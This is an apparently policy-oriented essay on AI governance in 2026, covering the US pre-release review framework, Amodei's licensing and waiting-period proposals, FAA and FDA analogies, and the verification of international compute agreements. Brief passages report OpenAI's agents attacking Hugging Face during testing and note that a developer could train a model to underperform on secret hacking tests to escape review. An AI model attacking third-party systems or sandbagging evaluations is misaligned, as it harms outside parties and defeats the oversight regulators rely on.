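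OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to about 20 companies that the government had approved, and to everyone on 9 July. It had not expected the government to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer networks. The limited release lasted 13 days, and OpenAI used them for further testing, so the delay probably did little harm.

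The White House says it finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline, but only participating companies can read it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Semafor reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked for it to be published. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act. On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) lists them as the seven-page framework, a draft executive order, and 28 messages telling AI companies which partners could have early access to a model.

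The government cites national security, among other grounds, for secrecy. National security is a good reason to keep the hacking tests secret, because a developer that knew them could train its model to do badly on them and so escape review. It is a weaker reason to hide who makes the decision, how long a review can take or what a company can do if it objects.

Adam Conner argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress) that the framework is voluntary in name only. He thinks OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. No act of Congress sets out the powers that officials are using, and Conner warns that they could secretly give one political party's national committee early access to a model and deny it to the other's, though he has no evidence that they have. In *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare),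 Conner (2026) adds that outsiders do not know whether the framework lets companies share models with other governments. If it doesn't, AISI could lose its early access to American models.

In June, one company lost permission to sell a model and another waited for permission, so "licensing" is a fair description of what happened that month. It is harder to tell whether the term still applies, because no company is known to have refused a request under the framework. Just Security argued that courts would quickly block a compulsory permit system that had no basis in law. But a court can act only if somebody sues, and a developer that needs the government's goodwill for its next model has a strong reason not to sue.

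Conner wants Congress to give the government a temporary power to restrict a model, with public disclosure, review by judges and perhaps a vote by Congress to overturn a restriction. Senator Mark Warner has introduced a bill that would make the NSA's review compulsory and enforce it with penalties, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

### Amodei's two proposals

In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed regulating frontier models much as the FAA regulates aircraft. Every model above a threshold of computing power would undergo tests for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. A government agency or government-licensed private firms could run the tests. The government could block a model only if it posed unacceptable risks in one of these areas.

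Drug approval is the best-known system of this kind, and it shows how much of the detail is still missing for AI:

| | US framework for AI, 2026 | Amodei's June proposal | US drug approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers review | Hacking ability, on a classified test | Computing power | Any new drug |
| Who tests | The government | An agency or licensed firms | The drug company, under official rules |
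| Standard | Not public | No "unacceptable risks" in four areas | Strong evidence that the drug works and that its benefits outweigh its risks |
| Who decides | The company, officially | The government | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) |
| Appeal | None in the order | Unspecified safeguards against favouritism | A hearing, then a federal court |

Amodei went further in November, proposing five principles for a federal law, which Parekh (2026) summarises in *AI*. Developers would have to assess a model's risks when they start training it or using it internally, as well as when they release it. The government or licensed testers could block training as well as release. Companies would host embedded evaluators and would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. They could not train or deploy models beyond certain levels of ability unless safety and security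 had kept up.

The extension to internal use fills an important gap. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test that involved no release, so a regulator that reviewed only finished products would have had no reason to examine them.

### A speed limit on AI that improves AI

The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI and each new model speeds up work on the next. Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has started with an experimental wait of 14 days, during which it won't use a new frontier model for research on making future models more capable, though work on safety and security can go ahead.

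If a company develops a model in 180 days and each model halves the time needed for the next, the following four models take 90, 45, 22.5 and 11.25 days, or about 170 days in all. A 14-day wait before work starts on each of them raises the total to about 225 days, and a 90-day wait raises it to about 530. As AI research gets faster, waiting takes up a larger share of the total. In reality, the company could keep working with its older models during the wait, so the delay would be shorter.

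The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks Anthropic's 14-day wait is far too short. He imagines an optimistic case in which six more generations of models follow once the process takes off. The six waits would total 84 days, which is little time to solve problems that researchers have worked on for years. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and wants to stop the car instead of slowing down.

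Amodei rejects a halt as neither possible nor desirable, and believes that careful developers can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most problems with today's models, but he does not accept that careful work and moderate caution will be enough for superintelligence. If he is right, a waiting period helps only if people use it to look for better methods and keep the model off until they find them.

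Both would leave states free to pass stricter rules for frontier AI and keep developers liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if the developers have followed every regulation.

A speed limit would also be hard to enforce. Someone has to decide whether a model is "significantly more capable" than the last one, and a developer could avoid the wait by making many small improvements. Safety research often improves a model's abilities too, so staff could label some forbidden work as safety research. An inspector would need records of what each internal model was doing, which is a good reason to combine the limit with embedded evaluators.

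### Innovation, China and self-interest

Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits on release could slow American innovation and let Chinese competitors win. Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. A 30-day review would use up a twelfth to a sixth of that lead if all work stopped, but a company can train its next model while officials test the current one, so it mainly loses sales. A 90-day ban on using a new model for research would set developers back more, because it slows the research itself and could apply to every generation of models. To address the risk of losing the lead, Amodei proposes restricting China's supply of chips at the same time.

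The political scientist Dave Karpf agrees that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but doubts that AI companies should set the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. A leading company gains if everybody slows down, since its rivals have less chance to overtake it. A large company can also afford compliance staff more easily than a small one.

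Anthropic has since gone public, and Parekh reports that its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the November essay, so investors did not seem to expect the plan to hurt the company much. Even so, Anthropic has accepted some real burdens, including a pause in the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. A proposal can benefit both its author and the public. Lawmakers can guard against the self-interested parts by exempting companies far behind the frontier, as Amodei suggests, and by letting someone other than the leading developers set the thresholds.

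The James Madison Institute worries instead that any power to block models will eventually become a political weapon. It prefers that companies agree to give CAISI their most capable models a few weeks before release, with no new law. But in June officials blocked a model anyway, using a law written for another purpose, which weakens this argument. A narrow law with a right of appeal might leave officials less room for abuse than no law on the subject.

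### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA, Amodei's model for AI regulation, relies heavily on delegated certification, in which the regulated company's staff or private firms do part of the regulator's checking. Some Boeing employees approve designs on the FAA's behalf while Boeing pays their salaries.

Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On each flight, a faulty sensor reading caused software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. Boeing originally designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016 it extended the software to low speeds and let it move part of the tail about four times as far. Boeing later admitted, in a settlement with prosecutors, that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA staff in charge of training requirements about this change. As a result, the manuals for airline pilots did not mention MCAS.

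A congressional investigation found warning signs in a 2016 internal survey of employees who acted for the FAA. Of those who responded, 39% had felt undue pressure and 29% feared the consequences of reporting it.

The FAA made a serious mistake of its own. Weeks after the first crash, its analysts estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and a second one crashed three months later.

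Delegation can work. American regulators used it for decades while flying became far safer, and the FAA told Congress in 2019 that doing all the work itself would take roughly 10,000 more employees. An AI regulator would be even shorter of experts. It could leave routine checks to others but have its own staff check the newest and most dangerous features, and cancel an approval whenever the company changes something important. Congress moved in this direction in 2020, when it gave the FAA a say in which Boeing employees act on the agency's behalf and created penalties for managers who pressure them.

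### Deadlines for new drugs

The FDA must approve every new drug before a company can sell it in the United States. In the early 1960s, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey refused to approve thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 babies, mostly in Europe. Her refusal is the classic argument for giving a regulator the power to block a product. But patients can also die while they wait for a good drug, and by the 1980s many people thought the FDA was too slow.

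Congress passed a law in 1992 that let the FDA charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers. In return, the agency promised to decide most applications by a deadline, at first 12 months, or six for urgent drugs. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that approvals bunched up in the last two months before the deadline. Drugs approved in those two months had 5.5 times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons, compared with drugs approved at other times.

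The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. Few drugs are withdrawn, so the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff also found errors in the data, which the researchers corrected while standing by their main conclusion. Difficult drugs may take longer to review, so some of those approved near the deadline may have been riskier to begin with. However, a larger 2012 study by Carpenter and other colleagues again linked approvals just before a deadline to more safety problems.

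Faster reviews may still have done more good than harm. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008) that quicker access to drugs under the 1992 law saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the loss from drugs that were later withdrawn at no more than 56,000 years, even if none of those drugs would otherwise have reached the market.

### Releasing too early or too late

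The same comparison for AI depends on how bad the worst outcome could be. Suppose a 30-day review costs society $2 billion in lost benefits and has an 80% chance of catching a flaw that would otherwise cause $500 billion of damage. The review is worthwhile if the chance of such a flaw is above 0.5%, since 0.5% × 80% × $500 billion is $2 billion. If the flaw would cause only $5 billion of damage, the chance would have to be above 50%. This is a reason to make review compulsory for a few extreme dangers, and a reason not to for ordinary faults, such as a chatbot that gives bad legal advice.

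Nobody can yet estimate well how likely it is that releasing or delaying a model will cause harm. Officials have reason to favor delay, because they will face an inquiry if they approve a model that causes a disaster, whereas hospitals may never know that a delayed model would have helped them find security holes. But governments that want to stay ahead of China also face pressure to approve models quickly.

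A regulator could also take longer over a model whose developer plans to publish the weights than over one that a company can withdraw. Anthropic was able to switch off two models in an evening because they ran on computers it controlled. Once a developer has published a model's weights, or a thief has copied them, nobody can recall them.

A staged release reduces both kinds of error. For 13 days, about 20 companies used GPT-5.6 while OpenAI kept testing it, much as a drug company first tries a new medicine on a small group of patients. Public rules could make this a routine step, with a time limit and a published method for choosing the companies. The law would also have to specify what happens if the testers have not finished by the deadline. Automatic approval would give a developer a reason to answer questions slowly. The regulator could instead get one short extension if it explained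 in writing what it still needed to know, and the developer could ask a judge to decide whether the explanation was good enough.

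## Oversight shared between states

A government can hold back a model trained at home, but not one trained abroad. Two rival states may both want limits on dangerous AI, because an engineered virus or an escaped AI agent would not stop at a border. Each may still refuse to sign an agreement, fearing that the other would keep training in secret and gain an advantage, as in the race model described earlier. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, adds that countries might not regulate their own companies unless they can see their rivals doing the same.

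States therefore need verification, a way to check whether the others are keeping an agreement. Inspectors have to confirm that a state's declared activities are what it claims and that it has no undeclared ones. They have to do this in time, because finding a secret training run after eight months is little help if the run would put a state decisively ahead in six. They also must not learn too much, because a state will not admit foreigners who could see its military plans while checking what its computers are doing.

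### How nuclear safeguards work

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with these problems for more than half a century. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept "safeguards", or checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

A state first declares all its nuclear material and describes the design of each nuclear facility. Each facility then keeps accounts of what came in, what left and what should still be there. Inspectors compare these accounts with the state's reports, count the items and measure samples. According to the US government's Brookhaven National Laboratory, inspectors also add up unexplained differences over time, since a thief might take a little at each step.

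Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. If the seal on a container is intact, inspectors can be fairly confident that nobody has removed anything. The IAEA made nearly 3,000 field checks in 2025, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

Routine inspectors may visit only agreed points in a facility. If the information a state provides is inadequate, the agency can ask for a special inspection elsewhere.

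In *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), published by the UN research institute UNIDIR, former IAEA safeguards head Olli Heinonen describes how the agency responds when something looks wrong. The state first gets a chance to explain. Serious cases go to the agency's director general and then to its Board of Governors, a group of member states, which can report the state to the UN Security Council. The agency can suspend technical aid, but it cannot physically stop anyone from taking nuclear material. By 2020 eight cases had reached the Board, which found Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Syria non-compliant.

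The inspectors cannot investigate every missing gram, so they work with a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. It is 8 kg for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, which has an increased share of the uranium-235 that bombs need, it is 25 kg of uranium-235. The agency aims to detect a loss of this size within one month if the material is ready for use in a weapon, three months if it is in spent fuel, and a year if it needs much more processing.

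The IAEA's significant quantity is partly a political choice. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) reports that the US Department of Energy's figure for plutonium is 4 kg, half the IAEA's. Adopting the lower figure would require inspections about twice as often, and Moore describes the agency as chronically underfunded.

### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and accepted inspections. Inspectors visited its declared facilities at the Tuwaitha nuclear research centre twice a year. The IAEA Bulletin (1992) put the declared areas at little more than a quarter of the site. Iraq carried out much of its secret weapons work in other buildings there, and the IAEA discovered the programme only in 1991, after Iraq lost the Gulf War.

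The agency already had the legal right to look for undeclared material, but it had mostly checked declared material, one facility at a time. Its accounts for those facilities could be correct even if the agency missed a weapons programme nearby.

In 1997 the agency's Board approved the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that states can choose to sign. It requires them to report on their whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste, and on related research. According to the IAEA, inspectors can enter any building on a nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already inspecting that site. They can also sample soil or surfaces away from declared locations, where traces of uranium may reveal secret work.

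UNIDIR notes that none of the eight states reported to the Board had an Additional Protocol in force at the time. The protocol may have deterred cheating, but states that planned to cheat also had good reason not to sign it. Even with wider access, inspectors rarely find it easy to show that something does not exist. For 2024, the IAEA could conclude that all nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use in only 75 of the 137 states with both agreements in force.

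### North Korea and the limits of detection

In North Korea the inspectors did find the problem in 1992, when their measurements did not match the country's declaration about its plutonium. North Korea refused a special inspection, and in April 1993 the IAEA's Board reported the country to the Security Council. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium programme the next year, and IAEA inspectors monitored the freeze.

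The deal collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. Between 22 and 24 December, North Korea cut the seals and disrupted the cameras, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Chronology*. The IAEA recounts that officials turned the cameras to the wall. The inspectors left on 31 December. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

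Inspections still gave other governments years of warning before the test, but they could not agree on a response that stopped the programme. An AI agreement would leave less time to respond, since a state that expelled inspectors might finish training a model within weeks.

Iran shows how quickly inspectors can lose track of nuclear material. *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (Kelly, 2026) gives the IAEA's estimate that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% before the US and Israeli attacks. That stock could contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or roughly ten significant quantities. As of June 2026, Iran had not told the agency how much survived or where it was.

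### Counting chips instead of plutonium

Computing power is the AI input most like plutonium in nuclear weapons, because training a frontier model takes many specialised chips that only a few companies can make. Data and algorithms, by contrast, are easy to copy and hide.

Take California's threshold of 10^26 operations, and a chip that can do 10^15 operations a second. In practice, chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume that training uses 40% of that speed:

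- Each chip does 0.4 × 10^15 = 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.
- The run takes 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds.
- A day has 86,400 seconds, so that is about 2.9 million chip-days.

A chip-day is one chip working for one day. The run takes about 2.9 million chip-days, a total that could serve as a significant quantity for AI. A state could complete it in 29 days on 100,000 chips, or in 289 days on 10,000. To catch a run before it finished, inspectors would have to visit a site with 100,000 chips at least every four weeks, but could visit one with 10,000 chips every nine months.

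A cluster of 100,000 chips is hard to hide. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, it draws 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* lists ten ways to check an agreement. A state can use several of them without the other state's permission. For example, it can look for the heat of a data centre from above, watch for unusual electricity use, and encourage insiders to report violations. Inspectors could also compare chip makers' sales with the chips they find on site.

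The count becomes less useful as algorithms improve. Physics mainly determines how much plutonium a bomb needs, but developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. If the computing required halved every year, the same abilities would take about 360,000 chip-days after three years, or 36 days on 10,000 chips. States would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each reduction would bring more companies and more harmless work under oversight.

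A state could also split the training run between sites. If it used a hundred sites with 1,000 chips each, every site would draw about 1.4 megawatts, which looks like ordinary commercial use. Distributed training used to lose much of its speed because the chips have to exchange results constantly, but a treaty meant to last cannot rely on that slowdown.

Counting training operations also misses the use of finished models. A state could steal a model's weights, or download published ones, instead of training its own, and then run thousands of copies to attack computer networks or design weapons. To limit this, an agreement would have to cover how chips are used day to day, and inspectors would need to know much more than how many exist.

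### Checking a computation without seeing it

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of how states could do this. It deliberately assumes difficult conditions, in which distributed training works well, algorithms improve quickly, and militaries and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work that a treaty might still have to cover.

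One proposal would let inspectors test a computation without reading its contents. Suppose two states ban training on instructions for making biological weapons. As one state's data centre trains a model, a device records a "cryptographic commitment" to each part of the work, a short code calculated from the data. The code reveals nothing about the data but would no longer match if anyone changed it. Later, that state sends the original data to a neutral data centre that both sides built and guard. Computers there check that the data match the codes and test them against the treaty's rules. The inspectors learn only whether the work complied.

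Inspectors need to check only a random sample of a training run. If 1% of the run broke the rules, testing 300 parts would give them about a 95% chance of finding at least one violation (1 − 0.99^300). But if the banned training took place on undeclared chips, there would be no codes to check. Iraq used the same gap at Tuwaitha. Finding undeclared sites would still require satellites, spies and chip sales records.

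The recording device could be part of the AI chip or separate from it. Some leading chips already have "confidential computing" features, which protect data during processing and can prove which program ran. States could start using these fairly soon, but they would have to trust the chip's maker. Nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, so Chinese officials may suspect a hidden function in an American design, and American officials may suspect one in a Chinese design. The two states could instead work together to make a simple device on older production lines and attach it to the network cables between chips. Harack and colleagues think such devices might take as little as several months of focused work, whereas building new checks into AI chips would take years. However, the network method still needs more research. States could also use both methods,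 so that a flaw in one would not ruin the whole scheme.

They estimate how well states could verify different agreements now, and after five years of serious effort:

| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of work? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Share AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
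| Pool resources for a common project | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies in data centres | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The "yes" for data centres is encouraging, given the difficult assumptions, but it depends on designs that still need testing. Harack and colleagues want more research on whether confidential computing can withstand extremely skilled hackers, and they say many questions remain about the cost of the network devices and the time needed to install them everywhere. Powerful gaming chips are another problem, because the best are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips and are already in people's homes.

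Weapons are harder to inspect because they move around and armies will not show rivals how the weapons work. A drone could have new software the day after an inspector approves it.

### Four ways to organise oversight

In 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested an inspection agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for the most capable AI systems. A permanent agency can train inspectors, keep records for decades and apply the same rules to small and large states. But the five nuclear-armed states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty accept IAEA inspections only at facilities they volunteer. An AI agency couldn't make the same exception for the leading AI powers, because it would have to begin with the United States and China. If it found a violation and followed the IAEA's procedure, it would refer the case to the UN Security Council, where both countries have a veto.

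*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a comparison of past security agreements, suggests giving the leading AI powers permanent seats or extra votes while still giving the rest of the world representation. This might persuade the leading powers to join, but it would also make it harder to rule against them.

Others propose a joint laboratory modelled on CERN, the particle physics centre that twelve European states founded in the early 1950s. Scientists from rival countries could work on alignment together and see what the others were doing. Harack and colleagues say pooled projects can be verified today because the members run them jointly. They cite the European Coal and Steel Community, through which France, West Germany and others shared control of industries that had supplied their wars.

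A joint AI laboratory would be much more expensive than CERN. In one quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent more than five times CERN's yearly budget on computing and infrastructure. CERN publishes its results and does no military work, while a laboratory that built frontier models would have to keep some results secret. Unless its members gave up their own large training runs, a joint laboratory would only add another competitor to the race, and if they did agree to stop, inspectors would still have to verify that they had. A laboratory limited to safety research would avoid most of these problems, since its members would have less reason to keep the results from each other.

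Under mutual monitoring, states inspect each other's data centres directly. The United States and the Soviet Union did this for missiles after signing a treaty in 1987 to scrap their intermediate-range missiles. American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet inspectors lived beside one in Utah. They checked large vehicles at the gate for banned missiles without touring the whole factory. The arrangement worked without an international agency and lasted until 2001. The treaty ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of breaking it.

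Data centres would be easier to watch in one way, because they don't move. But inspectors can see a missile leave the gate, whereas a finished model can leave through a cable or on a small drive. Inspectors at the gate could count the chips going in and out, but they would need the devices described above to learn what the chips were doing.

An agreement between a few powers could use any of these methods and would be quicker to negotiate. The United States and China have the leading developers, while Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands supply essential chips or the machines that make them. Together they could prevent most new competitors from getting enough chips. Other countries would resent rules they had no part in writing, and might build their own supply in response. But a small agreement can grow, and the United States and the Soviet Union wrote much of the NPT between them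 before nearly every other country joined.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) notes that international cooperation might be unnecessary if strict controls on chip exports and very strong security for model weights preserved the American lead. But this approach would depend on stopping nearly all smuggling and theft for years, and it would do nothing to prevent an accident at an American company.

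The most practical way to start overseeing limits on training seems to be for the United States and China to monitor each other, because they have the most to check and the least reason to trust an outsider's judgement. An agency could take over once the methods worked and more states wanted to join.

### What governments have agreed so far

Existing international bodies mostly share knowledge. A network of the government AI testing institutes described earlier first met in November 2024. Its ten members included the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, but not China. The members compare testing methods and run joint tests, which helps because two countries cannot agree on a danger level if they measure danger differently. The network cannot inspect a developer or a state.

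The UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 experts are to publish a yearly summary of the evidence on the risks, benefits and effects of non-military AI. The United States voted against their appointment in February 2026. A separate UN forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, brings governments together to discuss AI. The panel may help states agree on facts, as UN climate reports have done, but neither the panel nor the forum makes binding rules or checks compliance.

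The United States and China went a little further in September 2026, when Xi Jinping visited the White House. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the commitments each government published. The two governments set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to create a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The White House wrote that the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", while China's State Council wrote "in November 2026". The White House also said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text kept "AI".

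A channel like this could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had broken into a Chinese power company instead, Beijing might have mistaken it for an American attack, and a quick explanation from Washington could have calmed the crisis. But OpenAI did not know at first that its agents were responsible, and a government cannot pass on what its companies have not discovered or reported.

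The published commitments also do not specify what counts as an incident or how soon a government must report it. A channel does not guarantee that the other government will answer. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. On 19 November Trump said the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). These positions leave room for a deal between the two countries, since Trump was objecting to global rules. Trump also said he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported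 in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is the most specific commitment, but Voice of America reported that it appeared in no written statement released after the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

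"Involved" could mean that an officer studies each target carefully, or that the officer approves a hundred targets an hour without reading about any of them. A rival could not tell the difference from outside, and Harack and colleagues consider AI weapons the hardest category to verify. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden had affirmed a narrower principle, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put that principle in writing.

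Both governments could prepare for a stronger agreement without negotiating one. Harack and colleagues recommend that states start tracking AI chips and the machines that make them, and pay for research on verification devices. They also advise building AI data centres away from secret military sites, because a government that builds them together now will find it much harder to let inspectors in later.
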